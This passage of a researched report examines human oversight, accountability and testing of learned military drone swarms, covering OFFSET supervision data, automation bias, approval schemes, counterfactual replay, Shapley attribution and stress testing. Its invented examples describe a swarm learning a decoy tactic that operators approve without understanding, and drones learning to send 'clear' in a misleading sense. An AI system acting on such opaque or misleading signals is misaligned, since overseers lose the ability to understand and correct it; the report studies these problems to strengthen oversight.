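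The swarms in these experiments followed hand-written algorithms. Some of the best-known evidence about learned partners comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play with two programs without telling them which was which. One followed hand-written rules, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

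The teams' scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood it. This suggests that a learned partner can be harder to work with even when the result is no worse. The study is only indirect evidence about swarms, because the players had one partner, took turns and could think before each move, while an operator with fifty drones has far less time to work out the reason for a strange action.

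### What it meant to supervise a hundred vehicles

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding an offensive swarm, gives it as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for 55 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention, one person can handle 12 robots. For one person to handle 100 robots at five seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for more than eight minutes.

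The formula assumes that the operator deals with the robots one by one. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier experiments with ground robots, workload rose with the number of robots and overall performance often fell. An operator can avoid this limit by giving one order to many robots, provided the robots handle the details among themselves.

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms in mock towns on US Army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person could supervise such a swarm. They belonged to one of the two teams that built swarms for the programme, and their swarm combined small ground vehicles and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

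Supervising mostly meant starting tactics that people had already programmed. The team wrote mission plans and tried them in a simulator before the mission. During the mission, the commander loaded a plan and triggered its phases while wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could also order further tactics, such as surveying a building, from a menu and let the software choose suitable vehicles. Each vehicle then planned its own route. Adams, quoted in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

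The commander also had help from people who changed batteries and watched for safety problems, and from a team member who told the commander which plans and tactics to launch. Printed tags stood in for people and weapons, and a lookup table gave the meaning of each tag, so the swarm didn't have to recognise real ones.

Adams and colleagues collected data on two commanders over twelve shifts. Every five seconds, software estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It counted an estimate of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level.

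Some periods were much busier than the overall figure suggests. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 16% of the workload estimates in that time showed overload. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole two-hour shift. The team had only 91 physical vehicles ready, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated.

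The day's highest estimate came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked near the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload of the shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, during an attempt to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries. Understanding the swarm's state seems to have been among the hardest parts of the job, even though the tactics were familiar.

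The workload estimates are uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single large drone. The noise meter kept failing, so they filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Both commanders had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might find the work much harder.

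Adams and colleagues also didn't test whether the commanders could say what the swarm was doing or predict what it would do next. A person's workload can be comfortable because the swarm needs little attention, or because the display leaves out things that would need attention.

The commanders described how quickly control could deteriorate. One felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. He was once told to launch only the simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, and he knew a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Another time, the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, long enough for a drone flying at ten metres a second to travel 300 metres. He recalled that "we were flying blind", but the team kept giving orders.

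Launching a mission plan took little effort, but the same commander said there was no real way to amend the plan once it was running. He could only add separate tactics when something new happened. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one trained person can launch a large scripted swarm and keep giving it useful work. It is much weaker evidence that one person could notice and correct an unfamiliar tactic in a learned swarm of the same size.

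### Approving a plan without understanding it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. The more often the computer is right, the more reasonable this seems, because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake.

Suppose a swarm's software proposes 100 strikes and five of them are mistakes. An operator who examined every proposal would catch four of the five, leaving one. If the operator examines only one proposal in ten and approves the rest on trust, the expected number of mistakes caught is 5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4. On average, 4.6 of the five mistakes go ahead, although a person has approved every strike. (These figures are also invented.)

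Verbruggen reports that operators can trust machines too much or too little, and that stress, fatigue and boredom impair their judgement. Supervising a system is less tiring than controlling it directly, but operators are more likely to get bored and stop paying attention. If they then have to take over in an emergency, they must first work out what is going on, and they may not have time to do so.

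An operator may examine a swarm's proposed action carefully and still miss the plan behind it. In the earlier example, four drones earn the most reward by sending one of them towards an air-defence gun as a decoy. The operator might see a request to search an area, with a forecast of three targets found and one drone lost. An operator who approved this might think the loss was a risk of the search, without realising that the plan relied on sacrificing a drone. The request might also leave out the risk that shells fired at the decoy will fall on a village.

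Before the display could label a drone as a decoy, designers would have to discover the tactic themselves and write software that recognised it, because the trained policy may have no explicit representation of a decoy. Alternatively, the software could simulate the next few minutes and show the operator where each drone would probably go. This would reveal the flight towards the gun, but the operator would still have to notice it among the other routes and understand its purpose. The forecast's accuracy would also depend on how well the simulator predicted the enemy's actions.

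Too little trust also causes problems. An operator who sees one drone leave the others and fly at a gun may call it back, ruining a tactic that would have worked. Because of neglect benevolence, an operator who keeps interrupting may also make the swarm less orderly, then treat the disorder as a reason to interrupt again.

### Approving a mission or approving each attack

If people can't follow every drone, they could approve a swarm's mission beforehand and set limits on where and for how long it may act. Alternatively, each attack could require a separate human decision. Law and military policy have their own standards for human judgement, but how much control each approach provides is also a practical question.

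Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that human involvement has to shift towards the swarm as a whole to remain effective. They also reject the idea that interaction between machines inevitably removes human control. On this view, a commander exercises control by choosing the task, the swarm and the limits, and can do so before launch, when there is time to study the area and ask for advice. These decisions still apply if the enemy jams the radio. The OFFSET results offer some support, because launching a plan was fairly easy for the commanders, while choosing individual vehicles overloaded one of them.

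Verbruggen compares two air-defence systems whose limits are set in different ways. For each mission of the naval system Aegis, commanders write a doctrine that sets out how the crew may use the system in particular situations, and a person has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from pre-programmed modes. She cites the argument that Aegis therefore reflects the commander's intentions, while Patriot reflects those of its designers and testers. By the same reasoning, a commander who approves a swarm's mission has more control if the limits are written for that mission than if they come from a standard menu.

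How well an area and a time limit work also depends on what can enter the area. Suppose a commander checks that a road is empty and allows a swarm to attack vehicles on it for the next 30 minutes. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes, there is a 95% chance that at least one will appear during that time. A three-minute limit reduces the chance to 26%, but the swarm would still have to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones in about a quarter of missions.

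One argument for requiring a separate human decision for each attack is that the operator may know things the swarm doesn't. Barca notes in *A review of human swarm interaction* that operators can supply information the swarm's sensors can't, and can take responsibility for high-risk decisions. For example, an operator might have heard on another channel that an ambulance is using the road. Deciding on each attack separately also makes the outcome depend less on a forecast made before launch, which is especially useful when training may have produced unexpected tactics.

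The main drawback of deciding on each attack separately is the time it takes. If one person needs 30 seconds to judge each attack, 100 attacks take 50 minutes. The drones in the OFFSET exercise could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery, so a single operator could have judged between 20 and 40 attacks before the drones had to return. Armed forces could add operators, but would then lose part of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive. Supporters of separate decisions might reasonably reply that a swarm shouldn't attack faster than people can judge its targets.

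Separate decisions also need a working radio link. Without one, a swarm that strictly follows the rule can't attack. An enemy can therefore prevent attacks by jamming the link, and commanders may be tempted to allow exceptions. If the link works but requests arrive too quickly, automation bias can lead operators to approve them without properly checking them.

Much of this disagreement depends on how confidently a commander can predict, before launch, what the swarm might attack within its limits. Over an empty stretch of sea, a commander may be able to rule out nearly every unacceptable target, so asking for approval again before each strike adds little. In a town, a commander can't rule them out, and the case for a separate decision on each strike is much stronger. It is stronger still for a learned swarm, because the commander may know its success rate in tests without knowing how it chooses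 between possible targets.

Deciding carefully before each attack wouldn't control everything a swarm does. The decoy endangers the village without attacking, and two border patrols can each respond to the other by sending more drones before any attack comes up for approval. A commander therefore also needs to limit where the drones may fly and how many may gather in one area.

The two approaches can be combined. Verbruggen describes a design method that assigns each step in selecting and attacking a target to either a person or a machine. A swarm could search and move into position by itself but wait for a person to approve each target, so the number of decisions would depend on the number of targets rather than the number of drones. The Ukrainian unit that used Swarmer's software divided the work in a similar way. This arrangement is easiest to justify when the attack soon follows the decision,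 because if the drones take ten minutes to arrive, the person has approved the target as it was ten minutes earlier.

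## Why it is hard to explain afterwards what a swarm did

When a mission goes wrong, people will want a post-hoc explanation of why the swarm acted as it did. In an invented example, three drones, A, B and C, pass an air-defence gun while searching for targets, and 18 of the gun's shells land on a village. An inquiry has to establish what happened, which drones or interactions caused it, and why the policy chose the drones' actions.

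These questions need different evidence. A flight log may show that A flew at the gun, but not whether the gun would have fired anyway. A simulation may show that A drew the fire, but not what in A's observations led its policy to steer it towards the gun. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) likewise explains an agent's behaviour separately from the outcomes of that behaviour. Engineers may be able to identify why a drone turned, even if the turn made no difference to the village.

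### What happened

*Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a study of drone forensics, lists where investigators can find evidence. The operator's ground station holds most of the flight data, the flight controller keeps flight and error logs, and the data link carries commands, video and position reports.

When drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves, the ground station probably has fewer records of what they did, because their messages to one another need not pass through it. The station may also lack each drone's full observations, which investigators need to rerun that drone's policy. In that case, the best records are aboard the drones, and those that don't come back are often the ones that were closest to the event.

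Each missing log also removes evidence about interactions between drones. If four of twenty drones are lost with their logs, investigators still have 80% of the logs, but they have both logs for only 120 of the 190 pairs of drones, or 63%. For the other pairs, they may know that one drone sent a message without knowing whether the other received it.

The clocks used to time the surviving logs may also not match. Suppose B's log records a turn away from the gun at 10.4 seconds past the minute, and A's log records a turn towards it at 10.9 seconds. If each clock can be wrong by half a second, either drone may have turned first, and investigators can't tell whether A took over from B or B made room for A. Messages between the drones can sometimes show which drone turned first. If B turned after receiving a message that A had turned, A turned first, whatever the clocks showed.

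*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a method for working out the order in which agents without a common clock completed their tasks. The method matches up the agents' separate logs at the tasks that several of them completed together. It then produces a diagram with an arrow from one task to another if the first must have come earlier. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

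The method worked quickly in four simulated grid worlds with up to nine agents. The diagram of a mission by nine search-and-rescue robots had eight nodes, while an older approach, which graphed each robot's behaviour separately over 100 missions, needed 534. But in a simulated warehouse, the robots worked so independently that the method listed 153 possible conditions for a task and could confirm none of them. Boggess and colleagues proved that their diagrams are correct and complete, but the proof assumes a log from every agent, which an inquiry wouldn't have if a drone had been shot down.

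### Replaying the mission with one change

To find out whether A's approach caused the shelling, investigators can use counterfactual replay:

1. They restore a simulated copy of the mission to the moment before A turned towards the gun.
2. They change one thing, for instance by making A hold its position.
3. They let the simulation run on and count the shells that land on the village.
4. They compare the count with that of the unchanged mission.

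*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event e as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅])

where τ is the mission as it happened, U is its outcome, and τ[e → ∅] is the mission with e removed and everything after it rerun. If six shells land on the village when A stays away, A's approach had an effect of 18 − 6 = 12 shells.

Much of the recent work on replay concerns language-model agents, whose digital surroundings are easier to restore. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the record of a failed run isn't enough to separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. It cites a study of 150 runs, which found that agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. In the same way, investigators might blame the shelling on a radio dropout just before it, although similar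 dropouts had occurred in dozens of harmless missions.

Replays also have to allow for chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a step again from the same policy and measures how the spread of outcomes changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares every intervention with a placebo, an irrelevant change made at the same step. Suppose investigators change A's turn and shells hit the village in 40 of 100 replays. If shells also hit it in 42 of 100 replays with an irrelevant change, the turn hardly mattered. Comparing the 40 only with the real mission, in which shells did hit the village, would overstate the turn's effect.

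Fresh random events can also mislead. If a rare gust pushed A over the village, replays with new random weather will usually leave the gust out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) avoids this by drawing only chance events that are consistent with the observed run.

*ReplayRCA* acknowledges that it credits interventions that would have prevented the harm, which may not address its earliest cause. An order to retreat, given five seconds before the gun fired, might have saved the village, but the lack of that order doesn't explain why A was there. To narrow the search, investigators could use a method like the one in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which looks for states in which agents' choices don't fit together.

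### Dividing an effect among the drones

Replays with one drone removed don't show how much each drone contributed, because the drones affect one another. Suppose investigators rerun the mission with every possible subgroup, keeping the other drones at base:

| Drones that fly | Shells on the village |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 6 |
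| A, B and C | 18 |

Compared with the full mission, removing A prevents 12 shells, removing B prevents 12 and removing C prevents 6. These effects add up to 30, more than the 18 shells that landed, because the total counts joint effects more than once.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game, do add up to the total. The value for drone i is

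φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that doesn't include drone i. Here n is the total number of drones, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the outcome when only the drones in S fly. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the drones in S come before i if investigators add the drones in random order. The second bracket is how much the outcome changes when drone i joins S.

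A adds 6 shells when it comes first, 12 when it joins B, 6 when it joins C and 12 when it joins both. The weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, so

φ_A = 6/3 + 12/6 + 6/6 + 12/3 = 9

The same calculation gives 6 for B and 3 for C, which brings the total to 18. Removing A had the same effect as removing B, but A has the higher Shapley value because it draws fire even when it flies alone.

A single value for each drone may still not show how drones interact. A and B together bring 12 shells onto the village, six more than the sum of what each brings alone. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining group behaviour, therefore also gives each pair of agents a synergy score. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) reports individual and pair scores for a fight in the computer game StarCraft. One of three agents lured four enemies away, and the other two killed the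 enemy left behind. The agent that lured the enemies away got the highest individual score, 1.337, and the other two got the highest pair score. These scores fit what happened on screen, but they cover a single illustrative fight. They also come from the model that the agents trained with, not from replays with agents removed.

Three drones have eight subgroups, counting the empty one, but twenty have 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Replaying each of those subgroups a hundred times, at one second per replay, would take a single computer more than three years. If investigators wanted a value for every action instead of every drone, twenty drones with 60 actions each would have 1,200 actions, and the number of subsets of those actions would have 362 digits. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes such calculations feasible by sampling random orderings of the actions, so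 the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

Shapley values have more basic problems that sampling doesn't remove. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), which applies them to teams of learned agents, acknowledges that the values are averages and can't explain one specific action. The values also depend on what the absent drones do instead. If C circled near the gun instead of staying at base, it might draw fire itself, and every row of the table without C could change. A policy trained in a team of three may also behave strangely when flying alone, so some rows may describe situations that would never occur. A's share of nine shells also doesn't measure blame, which depends on law and on what people knew.

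### When a replay can't reproduce the mission

An enemy's reactions are particularly hard to replay. If investigators keep A at base but replay the gun's recorded movements, the gun fires at empty air and all 18 shells still land on the village. A's approach then seems to have had no effect. If they simulate a gun crew that reacts, they have to guess when the crew would have fired and at what, because the enemy is unlikely to tell them, and the result depends on that guess.

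The simulator also has to reproduce the wind, the terrain, the sensors and the radio links. A small error in A's reconstructed position can change A's next action, which changes what B observes. The simulated mission may soon differ greatly from the real one.

Investigators can test for this by replaying the mission unchanged and comparing the result with the logs. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, even existing methods for language-model agents don't include a measurement showing that the replay is faithful. A good match would be encouraging but not conclusive. Two simulators could both reproduce the real mission and still give different results for the mission without A, because the logs contain no evidence of what would have happened in that case.

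Investigators also need the weights the drones were using. If the policy was frozen, the developers should have a copy. If each drone kept learning during the mission, the only copy of A's final weights may have been destroyed when A burned.

### What the policy was responding to

Even if investigators establish from the logs and replays that A's approach brought the shells onto the village, they still have to explain why A's network made it approach.

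A saliency map marks the parts of an observation that most affected a network's output. For A, it might highlight the gun in the camera image. But that highlight would be consistent with several explanations, including that A was acting to draw fire or had misidentified the gun as a truck. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that explanations based on the maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. After testing such explanations on Atari-playing agents, they concluded that the maps are better for suggesting ideas than for explaining behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that researchers still used them mainly to suggest ideas.

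In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) went further by testing the ideas that such scores suggested. They trained simulated prey that lost a point when a predator touched them and received a smaller penalty for accelerating or turning. The reward had no term for grouping, but the prey learned to herd.

The researchers first used SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network's inputs instead of to a team's members. In this analysis, the nearest predator's position seemed to have the most influence on how a prey turned. They then trained new policies with parts of the observation hidden and tested them on 20 random seeds. The prey still lined up with one another when they couldn't observe their neighbours' headings, but stopped coordinating altogether when they couldn't observe relative positions.

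Next, Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, which the others couldn't see, at every point on the map and recorded how the policy would turn it. The turns changed abruptly along the lines where two predators were equally near, called Voronoi boundaries. The real prey gathered on this boundary and followed it when the predators moved. They stayed about 0.05 units from it, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written models, including those of Reynolds and of Vicsek and colleagues. Simple geometry therefore describes much of what the network does.

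SHAP alone would have been less reliable, because it gave different scores to a predator's east-west and north-south positions even though direction made no difference in the simulated world. The retraining also has a limit. It shows what learners need in order to herd, but investigators need to know what a particular network used on a particular day.

Engineers can also distil a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They run the network through many missions, record what it does in each situation and fit a tree to the records. One branch might send a drone at a gun if the gun is within two kilometres and no other drone is closer. But a tree that matches the network on 98% of steps may not match it on the step that investigators need to explain. If the mismatches were independent, the tree would match the network at every step in only about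 13% of hundred-step missions.

Using the decision tree itself to control the drones avoids this mismatch. Boggess and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Milani and colleagues that learns decision trees for several agents. If the trees were small enough to read, investigators could see the exact rule each drone followed, but they would still have to work out how the rules combined into a group tactic.

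### Answers to "when" and "why not"

People often want to ask about a specific choice rather than read a description of the whole policy. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a method for answering questions about when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) added questions about sequences, such as why the agents don't finish one task and then go on to another.

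The 2025 version by Boggess and colleagues works for agents that decide separately. To answer a "when" question, it collects diagrams from many simulated missions, marks the points where the agents completed the task, and searches for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes those points from the rest. A template then turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for conditions whose order is certain and "may" for the others. An answer might be that drone B must have found the road before A and C search the ridge, and that C may also need to have reported its position.

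In one test, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new mission summaries and 3.1 with the older graphs. In another test, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with the new answers, for all three types of question.

These answers describe patterns in what the agents do, but don't show what inside the network produces them. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the 2022 method's answers refer to likely paths rather than a particular run. An investigator who asks why A didn't go round the village may therefore learn what usually makes drones go round villages, which may not be what was different on the night of the shelling.

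### Policies with readable concepts

Designers can make an inquiry easier by building a readable stage into the policy before training. Grupen's *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) splits the policy into two functions:

ĉ = f(o) and a ~ π(a | ĉ)

An agent's policy can be split into two parts. The first uses the agent's observation to estimate concepts that people have chosen, such as a teammate's position. The second chooses an action using only those estimates. If two agents collide, investigators can compare their estimates to see which agent was wrong about its teammate's position.

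They can also overwrite an estimate and see whether the action changes. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used such corrections to partly offset the difference between simulated and real conditions. It also found that training with concepts was more stable and needed less practice.

For the shelling, A's log might show that A estimated the village to be two kilometres from its true position, which would point to a navigation error. If the estimate was right, investigators would have to look at how the policy used it. If no concept represented villages, they would have found a gap in the design, since the policy could take villages into account only through concepts that happened to correlate with them.

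The method depends on people choosing the right concepts, but a learned tactic may rely on a combination that nobody thought to name. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) therefore tries to discover the concepts instead. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language-model agents in the negotiation game Diplomacy, using a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into features. These features often, but not always, match ideas that people recognise, and a person still has to decide what each one means.

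### Signals that people can't read

If designers give the drones a radio channel and leave its use to training, each policy outputs a message as well as an action. At first the messages are random. If drone C happens to send a 3 when it sees a truck, and drone B happens to fly towards C after receiving a 3, the team earns more reward and training makes both habits more likely. After enough training the 3 works as a signal, although no designer gave it a meaning.

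The code is also largely arbitrary. With four situations and four symbols there are 24 equally good codes, and the random seed may decide which one the drones learn. In many systems, the agents exchange lists of numbers such as 0.31 and −1.20 instead of separate symbols, and each number may carry parts of several meanings. A complete radio log would then be of little use to someone without the policies. Records written in words help a great deal. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators could read the messages and reasoning of a large group of language-model agents.

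Investigators with a good simulator can test what a signal does by replaying the same situation and changing only the signal. If drone B climbs after receiving a 3 but stays low after receiving a 1, the signal affects its height. Investigators would need to repeat the test in many situations, because a 3 may have a different effect when B is low on battery.

Agents can also be trained to use signals that people can learn. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) limited agents to a fixed set of symbols and made them send messages only some of the time. These limits reduced performance little or not at all in standard test tasks. Human partners learned the code faster and better when the symbols came from learned prototypes than when they were arbitrary labels.

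A learnable code is still not a human language. To bring it closer, designers can collect the sentences that people would use in the same situations and change what training maximises to

mission reward + λ × similarity to those sentences

A larger λ makes the messages more readable but gives the mission less weight. Readable messages may also carry less information. If each message must be one of 16 words, the drones need three messages to name one of the valley's 1,000 patches. They may not have time to send all three on a jammed radio link.

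Familiar words can mislead too. Drones might learn to send "clear" whenever they are about to turn back, because their teammates then cover the gap. An investigator who read the word in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude that the drone had reported an area free of danger.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

More than one explanation can fit the replays of what a swarm did. In the valley example, two drones loitered above the road, and the designers supposed that the network had learned to look for trucks near roads. It might instead have learned to respond to any long, pale, flat strip of ground. Both explanations fit every replay in which the only such strip is a road. To tell them apart, the designers would have to simulate a valley with a dry riverbed. If the drones loiter there too, the explanation about roads is wrong.

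People are good at producing plausible explanations of what a swarm did. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 people who worked on swarms to explain why an imaginary drone swarm had suddenly stopped on its way to a disaster area. One thought the drones were charging their batteries, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and another that the faster drones were waiting for slower ones. Each explanation is reasonable, but the participants weren't given enough information to tell which was right.

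*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) studied how people test their ideas about what triggers a behaviour in a simulated driver. Four of the five participants who watched two selected videos guessed the trigger, compared with two of the eight who could search for their own clips at that stage. The search tool was more useful for checking guesses. Of the five users who guessed the right trigger at some point, four managed to confirm it. One participant said that even 100 more videos of the behaviour wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". The groups were tiny, but the participant's point applies to any inquiry in which investigators collect only examples that fit their theory.

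### Do explanations help people predict an agent?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

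Later studies mostly found some benefit. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people how a game screen would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Participants scored 50% on a test of the agents' strategies, compared with 37% in a similar study of saliency maps, but the explanations didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. *RACCER* (2023) limited such examples to situations the agent could plausibly reach. Its users correctly predicted 76% of the agent's actions, significantly more than users of GANterfactual-RL's examples.

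In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote explanations of an agent's behaviour. The odds that a participant correctly predicted the agent's next action were between four and 18 times as high with these explanations as with none or with simpler automatic ones. Explanations by human experts did not produce significantly different results.

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Participants in the GANterfactual-RL study were dissatisfied with explanations that improved their scores. Boggess and colleagues' mission summaries also clearly raised scores, but participants rated them higher than the older graphs on only one of seven qualities.

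These experiments used games or small simulated worlds, and mostly tested predictions of what an agent would do next. An inquiry, however, has to explain one past event, often an unusual one. A false explanation can also pass a prediction test. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the valley drones look for roads will still predict their behaviour correctly in every valley where the only pale strip is a road.

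### What swarm experts ask for

Naiseh and colleagues also asked their experts what they would want to know. The experts considered two imaginary failures after a hurricane, the sudden stop and a search that missed some casualties. The researchers then counted the topics of the explanations they suggested and the questions they would ask:

| Topic | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the drones | 24 | 18 |
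| Routes | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design, including training | 5 | 6 |

The experts most often asked about agreement between drones, for instance how many had detected the casualties, and next most often about the swarm's route. Only five of the 100 explanations concerned the swarm's design. That is probably too few for learned swarms, because the cause of their behaviour may lie in the reward or the range of practice missions. The experts may have been thinking mainly of hand-written rules.

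The surveyed experts also expected explanations to be much harder to produce for larger swarms. One warned of "an extreme cost" at 100 drones, and others asked for summaries, because an operator can't read a separate account from every drone. Several worried that poor communication would make explanations incomplete or out of date, and one suggested that software should measure how sound an explanation is before showing it. The survey was small, and most of the experts had worked on swarms for five years or less, so the counts are only a rough guide.

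### Is a swarm's reasoning alien?

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI, that the reasoning of swarms may be "fully alien to humans". They expect this to undermine oversight during a mission and complicate reviews afterwards. They argue that agents practise over millions of simulated games and can find strategies people would never consider, and that decisions spread across many agents are even harder to follow. They present this as a possibility and offer no experiment to test it.

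Mi and colleagues' results are evidence against the word "fully". The prey in their study learned a group behaviour that nobody had rewarded, yet the researchers found a short geometric description of most of it. Any experienced player would also recognise the StarCraft agents' tactic of luring some enemies away and attacking the rest together.

Other results support a weaker version of the claim. Jiang had the weights, the simulator and every log of his swarm, but could only guess why it did better when more of its radio links were cut. He might have found the reason with more experiments. Still, his case shows that even complete records may not be enough to explain a swarm's behaviour, and a military inquiry would usually have less information than he did.

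A tactic can also be familiar even when the reasons for choosing it are "alien". Any officer would recognise A's flight towards the gun as a decoy, but might not know why the network sent A and not B, or why the route crossed the village. Mi and colleagues answered similar questions about their prey by holding the predators still, testing the policy at every point on the map and training new versions. An inquiry could do much the same in a simulator if the developers supplied the weights and the training setup. But to apply the findings to the shelling, it would also need to know what A observed that night.

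## Testing by simulation, search and field trials

Testers have to find failures before they happen in the field, among many missions that go well, whereas an inquiry starts from a failure that has already happened. Testers also have to decide how much confidence a long series of successes justifies.

### What a clean record shows

If a swarm fails in a share p of its missions, the chance that n independent test missions all succeed is

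(1 − p)ⁿ

If a swarm fails on a fraction p of its missions, its chance of completing n missions without a failure falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 missions. A swarm that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

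One failure among the 30,000 raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. If the developers then retrain the swarm, the other 29,999 missions are evidence about a version they no longer use, so they have to start the count again.

The result also covers only the mix of conditions in the test. If testers distinguish five types of enemy, four states of the radio link, six swarm sizes, five kinds of weather and ten kinds of terrain, there are 6,000 combinations, and a separate guarantee for each would take 180 million missions. At one second per simulated mission, one computer would need nearly six years and a thousand computers about two days. Field trials at 100 missions a day would take almost 5,000 years.

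Testers could instead spread 30,000 missions evenly, with five for each combination. If none fails, the average failure rate over that mix is probably below 1 in 10,000. But if the swarm fails 30% of the time under one combination, it still has a 17% chance of passing all five of those missions, and that combination adds only 1 failure in 20,000 missions to the average. An enemy who discovered that combination would try to fight under it every time.

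A common compromise is to cover every pair of conditions, such as fog with jamming. This takes at least 60 combinations instead of 6,000, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when fog, jamming and a large swarm are present together.

Even the full 180 million missions would leave some doubt. If the swarm's true failure rate were one in 10,000 missions under every combination, about 300 of the 6,000 combinations would still show no failures by chance. The missions would also provide no evidence about snow if the testers hadn't included it among their five kinds of weather.

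### Searching for likely failures

Random sampling spends most of its effort on missions that go well. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for failures instead. The system under test stays fixed, and the learner controls its surroundings:

1. The simulator starts a mission.
2. At each step, the learner picks a disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft, and the simulator calculates how probable it is.
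3. The system under test responds, and the simulation moves forward one step.
4. The learner receives a reward for the mission and uses it to choose disturbances in the next one.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a reward with three parts:

- log p(x | s) for each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus if the mission ends in failure
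- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how close the system came to failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among missions that fail, the most probable one earns the highest reward. A crash caused by three independent gusts, each with a 10% chance, has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it earns more than a crash caused by a single gust with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Without this term, a search could return many failures that would almost never happen, since nearly any system fails in bad enough conditions.

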